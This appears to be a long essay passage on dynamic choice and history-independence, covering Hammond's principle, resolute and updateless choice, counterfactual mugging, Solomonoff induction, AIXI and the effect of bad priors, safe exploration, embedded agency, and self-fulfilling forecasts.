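In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina describes a parent who seems to break these rules for a good reason. She has two children, Ann and Ben, and one treat that she can't divide. She would be equally happy for either of them to have it, but would rather toss a coin than simply give it to one of them. This preference violates independence, which implies that an even chance of two equally good outcomes is as good as either one.

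Suppose Ann wins the coin toss. Ben could argue that his mother has the same three options as before. She can give the treat to Ann, give it to him or toss a coin, and a minute ago she preferred to toss. But she refuses to toss again and gives the treat to Ann.

If she ignored the first toss and kept the same preferences, she would have to keep tossing, and nobody would ever get the treat. Even one extra toss would be unfair if she allowed it only when Ben lost. He would have a 50% chance of winning the first toss and a 25% chance of losing it and winning the second, so his overall chance would be 75%.

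Her refusal depends on a past risk, since Ben had a fair chance and lost. Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that Machina considers such a risk used up, or borne, by the agent but still relevant. An agent of Machina's kind evaluates each remaining option together with the risks it has already faced, so it can carry out its original plan without changing its preferences.

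The parent doesn't seem any less objective for refusing to toss again. Suppose the children's father, who has the same aims, comes in after the toss and hears what happened. He would also refuse to toss again, and if he had tossed the coin himself, she would have accepted the result. The toss therefore belongs in the state, by the rule that a fact belongs there if another chooser would also face it. The parent takes the past into account but gives no special weight to her own part in it, so she is history-independent even though she seems to violate Hammond's principle.

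### Fairness as part of the outcome

A defender of Hammond's principle can reply that Ben has described the options too crudely. "Ann gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the treat because her mother chose her" are different outcomes, and the parent prefers the first. Suppose that, whichever child gets the treat, she values the outcome at 10 if the child won it in a fair toss, 8 if there was no toss, and 6 if she set aside the result of a fair toss first. At the start, tossing is worth 10 and choosing a child is worth 8. After Ann wins the toss, giving her the treat is worth 10 and tossing again is worth 6. The parent therefore maximises expected utility both when she tosses and when she refuses to toss again, and her refusal no longer conflicts with the principle.

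Hammond himself recommends this approach. He says that if someone remembers an earlier resolution and considers it ethically relevant, the description of the consequences should include the resolution and whether the person honoured it. He also accepts that the evaluation of consequences may depend on who is evaluating them, so the manager's promise to the farmers could count too.

However, this makes the principle very hard to violate. The manager could say that a dam finished by the person who approved it is a better outcome than the same dam finished by anyone else. The economist Amartya Sen argued that even if consequences are defined very broadly, judging acts by their consequences still differs from judging them by duties and rights. Hammond answers that the definition can always be broadened further. He admits that this makes consequentialism a tautology, and says it has meaning only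 once we specify which consequences count. He would rather debate which consequences should count.

The same problem of emptiness arose when the state included the whole history, and the comparison with a successor helps here too. The father would care about the toss, but the successor wouldn't care who had approved the dam.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, offer a less arbitrary way to describe the parent's aim. They discuss a similar example from the economist Peter Diamond, and suggest that a chance of getting something can be valuable in itself, and that the first part of the chance is worth more than the rest. If a half-chance of the treat is worth 0.6 of a treat to each child, tossing a coin is worth 1.2 in total, while giving the treat to one child is worth 1. They use the same idea to explain why many people prefer a bet with known odds to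 one with unknown odds. Because the aim helps explain choices in such different situations, it is less suspicious than one made up to excuse a single choice.

But Ben could use this idea too. After he has lost the toss, his chance is zero, and another toss would raise it to a half. A parent who cared only about her children's remaining chances would toss again. To explain her refusal, we have to suppose she also cares about the chance Ben has already had. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that attitudes to chances can sometimes justify violating Hammond's principle.

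### Resolute choice

Some agents can foresee that they will want to abandon their plans. An early example of Hammond's, which Lotito retells, is someone considering an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become addicted. But once he has started, he will prefer to continue.

Decision theorists distinguish three ways he could choose. A *myopic* chooser does what looks best at each moment, so he starts taking the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts that he wouldn't stop, so he rules out that plan and never starts. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a third approach, *resolute choice*, in which the agent lets his judgement at the start settle what he does later. If he can manage this, he takes the drug and stops, which is what he originally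 wanted most.

Besides resolute choosers whose tastes change, McClennen was interested in agents whose tastes stay the same but who violate independence. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave an example based on a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais. A woman will draw a ball at nine o'clock from an urn that contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If she draws an orange ball, she gets a prize, Q. If she draws a white one, she can choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

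If Q is nothing, then before the draw she is choosing between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people prefer the second. If Q is $1 million, she can have $1 million for certain, or accept a 1% risk of getting nothing in exchange for a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people then prefer the certain million. But once she has drawn a white ball, she can't win Q, so under Hammond's principle its size shouldn't affect her choice. Now suppose Q is nothing, she has the usual preferences before the draw, and she would take the certain million if offered only the final choice.

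| Type of chooser | Plan before the draw | Choice after a white ball | Overall prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Gamble | Certain million | 11% chance of $1 million |
| Sophisticated | Certain million | Certain million | 11% chance of $1 million |
| Resolute | Gamble | Gamble | 10% chance of $5 million |

Only the resolute chooser gets the prospect she preferred before the draw. The sophisticated chooser might pay someone to make the later choice for her. But the resolute chooser must turn down a guaranteed million that she would accept if there had been no draw.

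Lotito treats McClennen's solution and Machina's as substantially equivalent, because both kinds of agent carry out the original plan. But they differ in a way that matters for objectivity. At the moment of choice, Machina's agent wants the gamble because of the risk she has already borne, and a successor with the same preferences and information would want it too. McClennen's agent acts on her resolve and takes an option she would otherwise reject. A successor who inherited her present preferences but not her resolve would take the million. Resolute choice therefore violates history-independence, and the woman's preferences before the draw favour that violation.

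This is another form of the sunk-cost problem. If resolutions don't create reasons, as Ferrero argued, it's unclear why she should keep this one. McClennen could answer that people who can keep such resolutions do better by their own original standards. But after she has drawn the white ball, she can ask why those standards should outweigh her present ones.

Critics often point out that if an agent violates independence and starts afresh at every step, other people can exploit it with a series of trades, as the bookmaker exploited the engineer. Resolute choice offers some protection if the agent compares complete plans at the start, rejects any plan that is sure to do worse than another, and carries out the one it chooses. Refusing every offer is one of those plans, so no series of offers that the agent foresaw can leave it worse off in every possible outcome than if it had refused them all.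 The threat of exploitation is therefore a reason either to satisfy Hammond's principle or to stick to a plan, and doesn't by itself favour the first. An agent that can't foresee the offers has no such guarantee.

### Path-dependent preferences and missed gains

An agent that can't be exploited may still miss opportunities. John Wentworth and Nate Soares, who study the theory of agents, disagreed about whether preferences that depend on the path taken make an agent miss them. Wentworth pointed out that an agent can resist exploitation without a single consistent ranking of outcomes. It needs such a ranking only if it also accepts every certain gain, and he argued that many successful systems pass some up.

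His main example was a market. In a simplified version, Alice cares about peppers twice as much as mushrooms, and Bob cares about mushrooms twice as much as peppers. An outsider offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns a stock of 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she will accept, but if Bob owns the same stock, he will refuse. Earlier trades determine which of them owns the stock, so to someone who knew only its size, the market's response would depend on its past.

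Such a market can miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose one offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice refuses the first offer and Bob the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have lost nothing.

Soares objected that Wentworth had left out the distribution of the goods. If the outcome includes who owns what, the market's response no longer depends on anything hidden. This is like including fairness in the outcome, and it seems harmless here because any observer could check who owns the peppers. Soares also argued that capable traders would still get the gain. They would accept both offers, and then Alice would give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off.

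Even a ban on such payments might not stop them. Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One gives Alice $1 million and costs Bob a dollar, and the other does the reverse. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

Wentworth replied that the organs of a body don't make side payments to one another, and that real markets contain people who coordinate badly. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding exploitation, but didn't think this would be true of sufficiently capable agents. By the end, they disagreed mostly about which systems are worth studying. The case against path-dependence seems weaker than the case against being exploitable, because it depends on whether the winners can compensate the losers, or both can agree in advance to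 share the risk.

If the offer that favours Alice arrives, keeping an agreement of that kind costs Bob a dollar and brings him nothing. His reason to accept the offer is that he would have received $1 million if the other one had come. If he considers only the part of the decision tree that remains, he will refuse.

### Judging from before one's history

*Updateless choice* turns Bob's reasoning into a general rule. An updateless agent works out which policy looks best from its prior, and follows that policy whatever it later observes. Wei Dai proposed a decision theory of this kind in 2009. Updateless choice resembles resolute choice, but a resolute agent keeps to a plan it made, while an updateless agent follows the policy it *would* have chosen, even if it never had the chance to choose one. The manager's copy came into existence a minute ago and has never resolved to do anything, but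 she could still be updateless.

The usual test case is *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov. A being that can perfectly predict people's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the being asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the being gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and you knew nothing about the arrangement until now. Should you pay?

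If you start from your present situation, you can lose $100 or keep it, so you should refuse. Hammond's principle leads to the same answer as long as money is all you care about. But from before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays.

An agent that maximises expected money can still face this conflict, because the branches are no longer independent. In the survey example, the value of sound rock cancelled out because it was the same under both plans. Here heads is worth $10,000 if you would pay on tails and nothing if you wouldn't. The parent looked back because she cared about fairness as well as who got the treat, but the person who pays the $100 may care only about money.

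The answer also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the prize on heads were smaller. An updateless agent that maximised expected money would pay if the prize were more than $100. If the agent had $1,000 and its utility was the logarithm of its wealth, the prize would have to be more than about $111. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows agents to give less weight to good outcomes that are uncertain. On one version, which gives a 50% chance of the better outcome a weight of only 25%, the prize would have to be more than $300. With a prize of $200, the first two agents would pay and the third would refuse. Their disagreement is compatible with history-independence, because they have different aims.

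Updateless choice can remove the influence of the manager's pride. She chooses a policy as if she had not yet approved the dam, so she has no past decision to defend, and the best policy might be to stop if finishing would cost more than the water is worth. In an ordinary case like this, an agent that updates its beliefs would choose the same policy, for the reason the survey example illustrates.

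The results differ when other people can predict what she will do. Suppose farmers will plant orchards only if they can tell that the ministry will finish the dam whatever happens. Costs have an 80% chance of staying low, in which case the orchards will add 30 units of value. They have a 20% chance of rising so much that finishing leaves everyone 50 units worse off than cancelling, even with the orchards. From the start, a policy of finishing regardless is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 50 = 14 units more than a policy of stopping if costs rise. If costs do rise, the updateless manager finishes a dam that isn't worth finishing. She may appear to be honouring sunk costs, but an updateless successor with the same prior would finish it too.

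### Which prior, and why defer to it

An updateless agent looks objective in one respect. It can respond differently to heads and tails, but it judges its policy from the same standpoint whatever happens to it, so having chosen the dam doesn't make it judge dams more favorably.

However, updateless choice protects an agent's decisions from later events by letting its prior influence them permanently. In counterfactual mugging, paying is the better policy if the prior probability of heads is more than 100/10,100, or just under 1%. Suppose two updateless agents see the coin land tails, but one started with a 50% probability of heads and the other with 0.5%. The first pays and the second refuses, even though they want money equally, have the same options and agree about how the coin landed. If both had updated on the result, their earlier disagreement would no longer have mattered and both would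 have refused.

If the two agents' priors came from different upbringings or designers, this seems to violate history-independence. A defender could answer that a prior is partly an aim, since it determines how much the agent cares about each way the world might have gone. The two agents would then have different aims, but neither could appeal to the coin to show that the other was wrong.

One response is to use the beliefs that the agent started with, but some agents never had suitable ones. Someone who came into existence after the toss and has always known that the coin landed tails would have to reconstruct a state of ignorance they were never in. It's also unclear how much ignorance to reconstruct. Suppose the being uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. You might pay if the fact were a remote digit of pi, which you could easily have been unsure about, but it would be strange to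 pay because you could once have been unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2.

The prior also has to assign probabilities to beings the agent has never met. A second being might pay $10,000 on heads only to people who would *refuse* to pay on tails. If the agent thought it equally likely to meet either being, and couldn't tell them apart, the two prizes would cancel out and it should keep its $100. The usual answer to counterfactual mugging therefore depends on the agent being much more likely to meet the first kind of being. Hedden's single rational prior, if there is one, would determine how likely each kind is.

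Even if everyone accepted the same prior, an agent could ask why it should still defer to that prior after learning more. Supporters of paying point out that people who would pay do better on average than people who wouldn't. Before the toss, anyone who knew about the arrangement and wanted money would choose to become someone who pays, if they could. A programmer building an agent to face this being would make the agent pay for the same reason.

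But those are reasons to want the policy before the toss. The person who has seen tails knows that the $10,000 isn't coming, and they needn't share the programmer's expectations. Hedden's advice was to defer to people with more evidence, and someone judging from the prior has the least evidence of all. A supporter can reply that the person who pays knows the coin landed tails, but thinks their decision should also take into account what they would have received on heads. The two sides can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether an agent should care about possibilities it knows didn't happen.

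An updateless agent can still learn in the ordinary sense, since its policy can be to trust the contractor less after ten years of low estimates. But it judges that policy using only its prior. If the prior assigned too low a probability to contractors being dishonest, the policy may respond too slowly to the invoices, and nothing in them will lead the agent to choose a different policy. How much a bad prior can harm even an ideal reasoner is partly a mathematical question.

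## Mathematical results on ideal predictors and ideal agents

Mathematicians have studied how a bad prior affects ideal predictors, which only predict what they will observe next, and ideal agents, which also act. Both are imaginary reasoners with unlimited time and memory. A bad prior adds only a limited amount to a predictor's total error, however long the predictor keeps observing, but it can mislead an agent forever because the agent's choices determine what it observes.

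### Solomonoff induction

Suppose a predictor watches a sequence of 0s and 1s and, before each bit, gives a probability that the next one will be a 1. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to do this that takes account of every pattern a computer could produce. It uses a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program of n bits gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The prior probability of a sequence x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

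M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

(The sum doesn't count a program again with extra bits added to the end.) The probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the sequence x followed by a 1. When a program predicts a bit incorrectly, it drops out and the remaining programs share the weight. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that after a long run of 1s, the probability of another 1 approaches certainty.

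The philosopher of science Tom Sterkenburg explains how well this works in *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026). A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that actually came suffers a loss of −log₂ p. That is 1 bit if p was a half and 3 bits if it was an eighth. Now take any rival predictor, q, that the machine can run with a 100-bit program. Solomonoff's mixture includes q with a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so

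M(x) ≥ 2⁻¹⁰⁰ × q(x)

for every sequence x. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total loss can never exceed the rival's by more than 100 bits, whether it has seen a thousand observations or a trillion.

The weights depend on the choice of computer, since a program that is short on one may be long on another. But any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program. If this takes at most c extra bits in either direction, the *invariance theorem* implies that the two predictors' total losses never differ by more than c, so the average difference per observation becomes negligible as observations accumulate. If the bits come from a random process that a computer could simulate, both predictors' probabilities also converge on the true ones with probability 1.

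This is close to what an objective model requires, because inquirers who start from different places end up with the same description. But the constant c can be enormous, so two predictors may disagree for a very long time. Sterkenburg also points out that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea to agents in 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, acts in steps. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probabilities of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. AIXI gives a prior weight w(ν) to every computable environment ν, with more weight on simpler ones, and follows the policy π that maximises

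Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν), over all computable environments ν.

V(π, ν) is the expected average of the rewards π receives in ν, with later rewards given less weight. A value of 1 means that π always receives the maximum reward.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under its prior, although others may do better in particular environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a variant that predicts its future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment. It also needs a prior, but over ways of predicting rewards.

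AIXI is history-independent. It updates its beliefs by conditionalization and maximises expected reward, so the argument from the survey of the rock under the dam applies to it. If a second AIXI with the same prior took over the first one's record of actions and observations, it would make the same choice as the first, except perhaps when two actions were equally good. This holds even if the choice concerns a dam that the first one had approved. But two AIXIs with different priors might choose differently given the same record.

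AIXI also learns from experience. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that its estimate of the reward its own policy will bring converges to the true value. But it may never find out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### Two doors

For example, an agent can stay at door A, which gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, or go through door B, which gives either 1 at every step or nothing at every step. It can leave door A at any time but can never return from door B. Two agents, Bold and Cautious, both want as much reward as possible, and neither has any evidence about B. Bold thinks the probability that B gives nothing is 0.4, while Cautious thinks it is 0.6.

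Going through B has an expected reward of 0.6 per step for Bold and 0.4 for Cautious, so Bold goes through and Cautious stays. Cautious then receives 0.5 from door A, which it would have received whether B was good or bad, so its beliefs about B don't change and it stays again. After a million steps it still assigns a probability of 0.6 to B being bad. If B is good, Cautious will miss half the reward it could have had, although every choice it makes is rational by its own beliefs.

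Suppose instead that the two only have to predict what door B will pay someone else. A predictor sees the next observation whatever it predicted, whereas an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so both learn whether B is good after one prediction. If it is, Bold loses 0.74 bits on that prediction and Cautious loses 1.32. Neither loses anything after that, so their total losses never differ by more than about 0.58 bits.

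The agents remain divided partly because B is irreversible. Suppose they could return after one step, and each step's reward counted for 90% as much as the one before. Trying B once would then be worth

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67

to Cautious, compared with 0.5 for staying at A. Both agents would try B, and from then on they would agree. Cautious would have to be at least 91% sure that B was bad to refuse even a trial.

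Bold and Cautious have the same aims, options and evidence, but they choose differently because they have different priors. If Hedden is right that there is only one rational prior, at least one of them has made a mistake. If Cautious has, it can't correct the mistake by being more honest with itself, as the manager could if she noticed her pride. Cautious already reads the evidence without bias, but it never gets the evidence it needs to correct its prior.

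### Priors that make AIXI follow any policy

Cautious considers only two possibilities, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI, which considers every computable environment, is no less dependent on its prior. No invariance theorem is known for AIXI, and they argue that there can't be one.

Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. It starts with any policy that a computer could follow, such as "always finish what you have started", and an ordinary mixture ξ of all computable environments. A new environment, ν, behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. The dogmatic prior gives a weight of ½ to ν and ε/2 to ξ, where ε is a small number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is as legitimate a universal prior as any other.

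As long as the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so the probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, that probability is about 99%, and departing from the policy can be worth at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 1%, of the maximum reward. The agent therefore keeps to the policy whenever it expects the policy to bring more than 1% of that maximum, and so never discovers that departing from it would not be punished.

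An ideal agent with this prior would finish every dam it began unless the prospects were almost hopeless, because it would expect to be punished for stopping. A successor with the same prior would do the same, so comparing the two would show no influence of the past, even though both behaved very badly. History-independence therefore rules out errors that come from the agent's past, but not errors that come from its prior.

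A dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail at simple tasks. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its prior favours a policy that gets only every third bit right. It will follow that policy and earn a third of the possible reward, while random guessing would earn half. If AIXI maximises reward over only a fixed number of steps, then for any policy there is a universal prior that makes that policy the only optimal one. There is also an *indifference prior* under which every policy is equally good, because under this prior the environment scrambles AIXI's actions at random before they take effect.

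An agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at predicting sequences, because the threat of a bad future can't deter it. Bayesian agents also learn to act optimally in certain environments where they can always return to any earlier state, as long as they look further and further ahead.

### Measures of a good agent

AIXI's choices depend heavily on its prior. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward averaged over all computable environments, the same quantity that AIXI maximises. This measure also depends on a prior, so it is not a neutral way to judge AIXI's choices. AIXI gets the highest possible score provided that the measure uses AIXI's own prior.

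Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score close to the minimum on Legg-Hutter intelligence if the measure uses a different prior from AIXI's. For example, the measure could put 99.9% of its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI would then score at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action would score at least 0.999. With a suitable prior, almost any computable policy, including doing nothing, can come close to the top score. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

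*Pareto optimality* is a standard that needs no prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy when the environments considered are all the computable ones. To see why, suppose policy B does better than policy A in some environment. The two policies must then act differently after some history. There is a computable environment that first produces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the action A would take and 0 forever otherwise. B does worse than A in that environment, so B can't be at least as good as A everywhere.

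Since these results rely on peculiar priors, one could respond by looking for a natural prior. One proposal is to accept a computer only if it has a short translation to and from some reference computer. Leike and Hutter calculate how long the translations are for the priors they built. When ε is 0.01, the computer behind the dogmatic prior needs at most 7 extra bits to run the reference computer's programs. In the other direction, the translation needs enough bits to describe the reference computer, ε and the favoured policy, which may be few if the policy is simple. Someone also has to choose the reference computer. Markus Müller tried to find a natural one by studying how easily universal computers simulate each other, but the stable distribution this required doesn't exist.

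Averaging over all universal computers doesn't remove the dependence on a starting point either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) puts a prior on universal computers and mixes the predictions each would give. He proves that the resulting priors are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors. The remaining dependence does limited harm in prediction, because the mixture's average excess error still goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

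*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone could agree on one computer as a *Schelling point*, an option that people can settle on because it stands out. This convention would give Bold and Cautious a common prior, so they would choose the same door, but it could still be the wrong one.

### Exploring until the prior no longer matters

Another remedy is to change how the agent chooses. In *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, then updates its beliefs and draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that, however little weight the prior gives the true environment, as long as it gives some, the expected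 difference between the agent's prospects and the best available from its position shrinks to zero over time. They call the agent optimal "in an objective sense".

If Cautious used Thompson sampling, each draw would have a 40% chance of selecting the environment in which B is good, and Cautious would then go through door B. The chance that it would still be at door A after ten draws is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Any agent that wasn't already certain that B was bad would eventually try it, so Bold and Cautious would both learn whether B is good.

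But if B is bad, both get nothing from then on. They still count as optimal under the theorem, because optimality is measured against the best an agent could do from its current position, and every action behind a bad door B is equally useless.

A stricter standard is *regret*, the reward an agent has lost by not following the best policy from the start. An agent behind a bad door B adds 0.5 to its regret at every step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no agent can guarantee that its average regret will go to zero in all environments, because some contain traps. In *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues show that the average regret of Thompson sampling does go to zero when the environment is *recoverable*, which roughly means that an agent can switch to the best policy late and still recover most of the reward it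 could have had.

Later work strengthened the guarantee but did not remove the danger. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. If Inq plans only a limited distance ahead, its prospects converge to the best available with probability 1, not just on average, in every computable environment.

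### When exploring is ruinous

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that any agent certain to become optimal in every computable environment will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They assume that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every course of action. Suppose it tries some course of action ten times and never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but would give it the maximum reward forever after an eleventh attempt. The agent must learn to act optimally in that environment too, so it has to make the eleventh attempt. The same argument applies to the twelfth attempt and every later one.

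If an agent keeps trying something that has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. It can avoid near-certain destruction only if it becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss of ability incapacitation, because a real-world agent that could no longer do anything so dangerous would also have lost many other abilities.

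One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

A Bayesian agent can decide that such a test isn't worthwhile. In another example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is an even chance that the second action will never give a reward. With later rewards discounted by 10% per step, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and the agent never tries it again. The agent might therefore miss a reward that became available at step 101. Cohen and colleagues think that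 giving up can be reasonable, since an agent that never gives up will eventually do something ruinous.

An agent can avoid this dilemma if someone else already knows which risks to avoid. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor choose. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent's average regret goes to zero even when some mistakes are irreversible, and that it asks for help less and less often.

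These agents depend less on their own priors because they can use what someone else knows, but they may also inherit that person's limitations. If Mentee's mentor had always stayed at door A, Mentee could stay there too and still satisfy its guarantee, even if door B were good.

### Agents that are part of their world

In the results so far, the agent stands outside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't in the game. AIXI is defined as if nothing in the environment could alter its policy. A real agent has a body or runs on a computer, and the world can damage or change either. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant used the term *embedded agency* for when an agent is part of the world it has to understand.

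AIXI can't include itself in its own model, because no computer program can carry out its calculations exactly and it only considers environments simpler than itself. If two AIXIs met, neither would have a hypothesis that described the other. The theorems about learning would then no longer apply, because they require a *grain of truth*, which means that the prior must give some weight to the true environment.

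One solution is a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that gives consistent answers to agents trying to predict one another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles to construct strategies that have a grain of truth in any computable game. A program can approximate these strategies with successively better guesses, although it may never be able to compute how close they are. Even if they don't know the game at first, players who use Thompson sampling converge on an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone.

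Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and let the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. When such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it reasons that if it cooperates, its copy almost certainly will too, so it cooperates. An agent that treated its choice as separate from the rest of the world would betray its copy. Meulemans and colleagues show that a prior favouring simple worlds encourages the cooperative agent's reasoning, because a world containing two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one containing two unrelated agents. They prove that their agents come to act nearly optimally by their own beliefs, but Cautious was also acting optimally by its own beliefs when it stayed at door A.

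An agent that predicts itself can also use its history as evidence of what it will do. Suppose the manager has abandoned her last three projects halfway and must decide whether to begin the second stage of the dam, which is worth beginning only if someone finishes it. Her record is evidence that she won't. The successor can read the same record, but it isn't evidence about what he will do, so he might be right to begin the second stage when she would be wrong to.

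This is still consistent with history-independence, because her record matters here only as evidence of a tendency she still has. A successor who knew he had the same tendency should also decline to begin.

Including the agent's actions in what it predicts can also make learning harder. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that applies Solomonoff's method to actions and observations as a single sequence. Even in a very simple environment, where the reward is 1 when the agent chooses 1 and 0 when it chooses 0, there are some sequences of actions for which the predictor never learns this rule. These sequences are too complex for any computer to generate, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one. A standard adjustment that makes the predictor's probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn any environment that involves no chance.

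### From ideal agents to real ones

No real reasoner can use Solomonoff's method exactly, for a reason that Putnam found in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence that the predictor will never learn. At each step, the computer calculates the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and chooses a bit with a probability of no more than a half. The argument does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor, but only because no computer can run it.

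Sterkenburg concludes that every usable method of learning must favour some patterns over others, and that it is better to examine this bias than to aim for a universal method. He also describes the philosopher Sven Neth's dilemma for supporters of Solomonoff induction. If they answer that real reasoners can use an approximation, they can no longer rely on the theorem that different starting points lead to the same predictions, because two approximations may never agree.

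*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (October 2026) considers predictors that have learned to imitate Solomonoff's method with an average error of η. If such a predictor is tested using a different reference computer, the guarantee on its average performance keeps the same form, but the bound is looser. An exact predictor's bound grows by a multiple of c, and the approximate predictor's bound grows by a further multiple of 4ᶜ × η. If c is only 10 bits, 4ᶜ is about a million, so the guarantee may be of little use unless the imitation is extremely accurate. No one has proved a better guarantee, but the predictor may do much better in practice.

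The theorems about agents make strong assumptions. They give the agent a fixed reward to maximise, so they don't cover an agent that comes to value something new, such as a dam it has built. The theorems on exploration describe only long-run behaviour, and Leike and colleagues point out that an agent can satisfy them however lazy it is for any finite period at the start. The dogmatic prior shows that considering every possibility and updating perfectly would not be enough to stop an agent from behaving dogmatically, but it doesn't show that real agents have such priors.

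Real agents can also learn from what happens to others, which Cautious could not. If Cautious could watch Bold go through door B, it would learn B's reward without taking the risk. A ministry that is afraid to build a dam can look at dams that bolder ministries have built, and people with different priors can explore for one another in this way. This works less well when cases differ. If the manager cancels the dam and its river valley is unlike any other, she and her successor may never find out whether the dam would have been worth finishing.

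## Whether a system that only predicts can avoid acting

The mathematical results in favour of predictors assume that a forecast has no effect on what it forecasts. This assumption is safe for astronomy and for icebergs, which do not respond to a captain's warning (Levmore 2026, *Capital Markets and Oracles*). But people respond to forecasts, so a system that only predicts may still affect the world.

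### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a newspaper publishes the risk that a bank will suffer a run, in which so many customers withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them all. If the newspaper announces a low risk, most customers stay calm, and the chance of a run is 5%. If it announces a high risk, many panic, and the chance is 90%. Either forecast, 5% or 90%, will therefore be accurate once people have read it. Over a hundred similar banks, about five runs would follow if the newspaper always said 5%, and about ninety if it always said 90%, so its record would look accurate in both cases.

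These are self-fulfilling predictions. Even if the newspaper knew everything about the bank and its customers, accuracy would give it no reason to publish one figure rather than the other. By publishing either, it in effect chooses whether the bank is likely to survive. Publishing nothing would also lead to some probability of a run.

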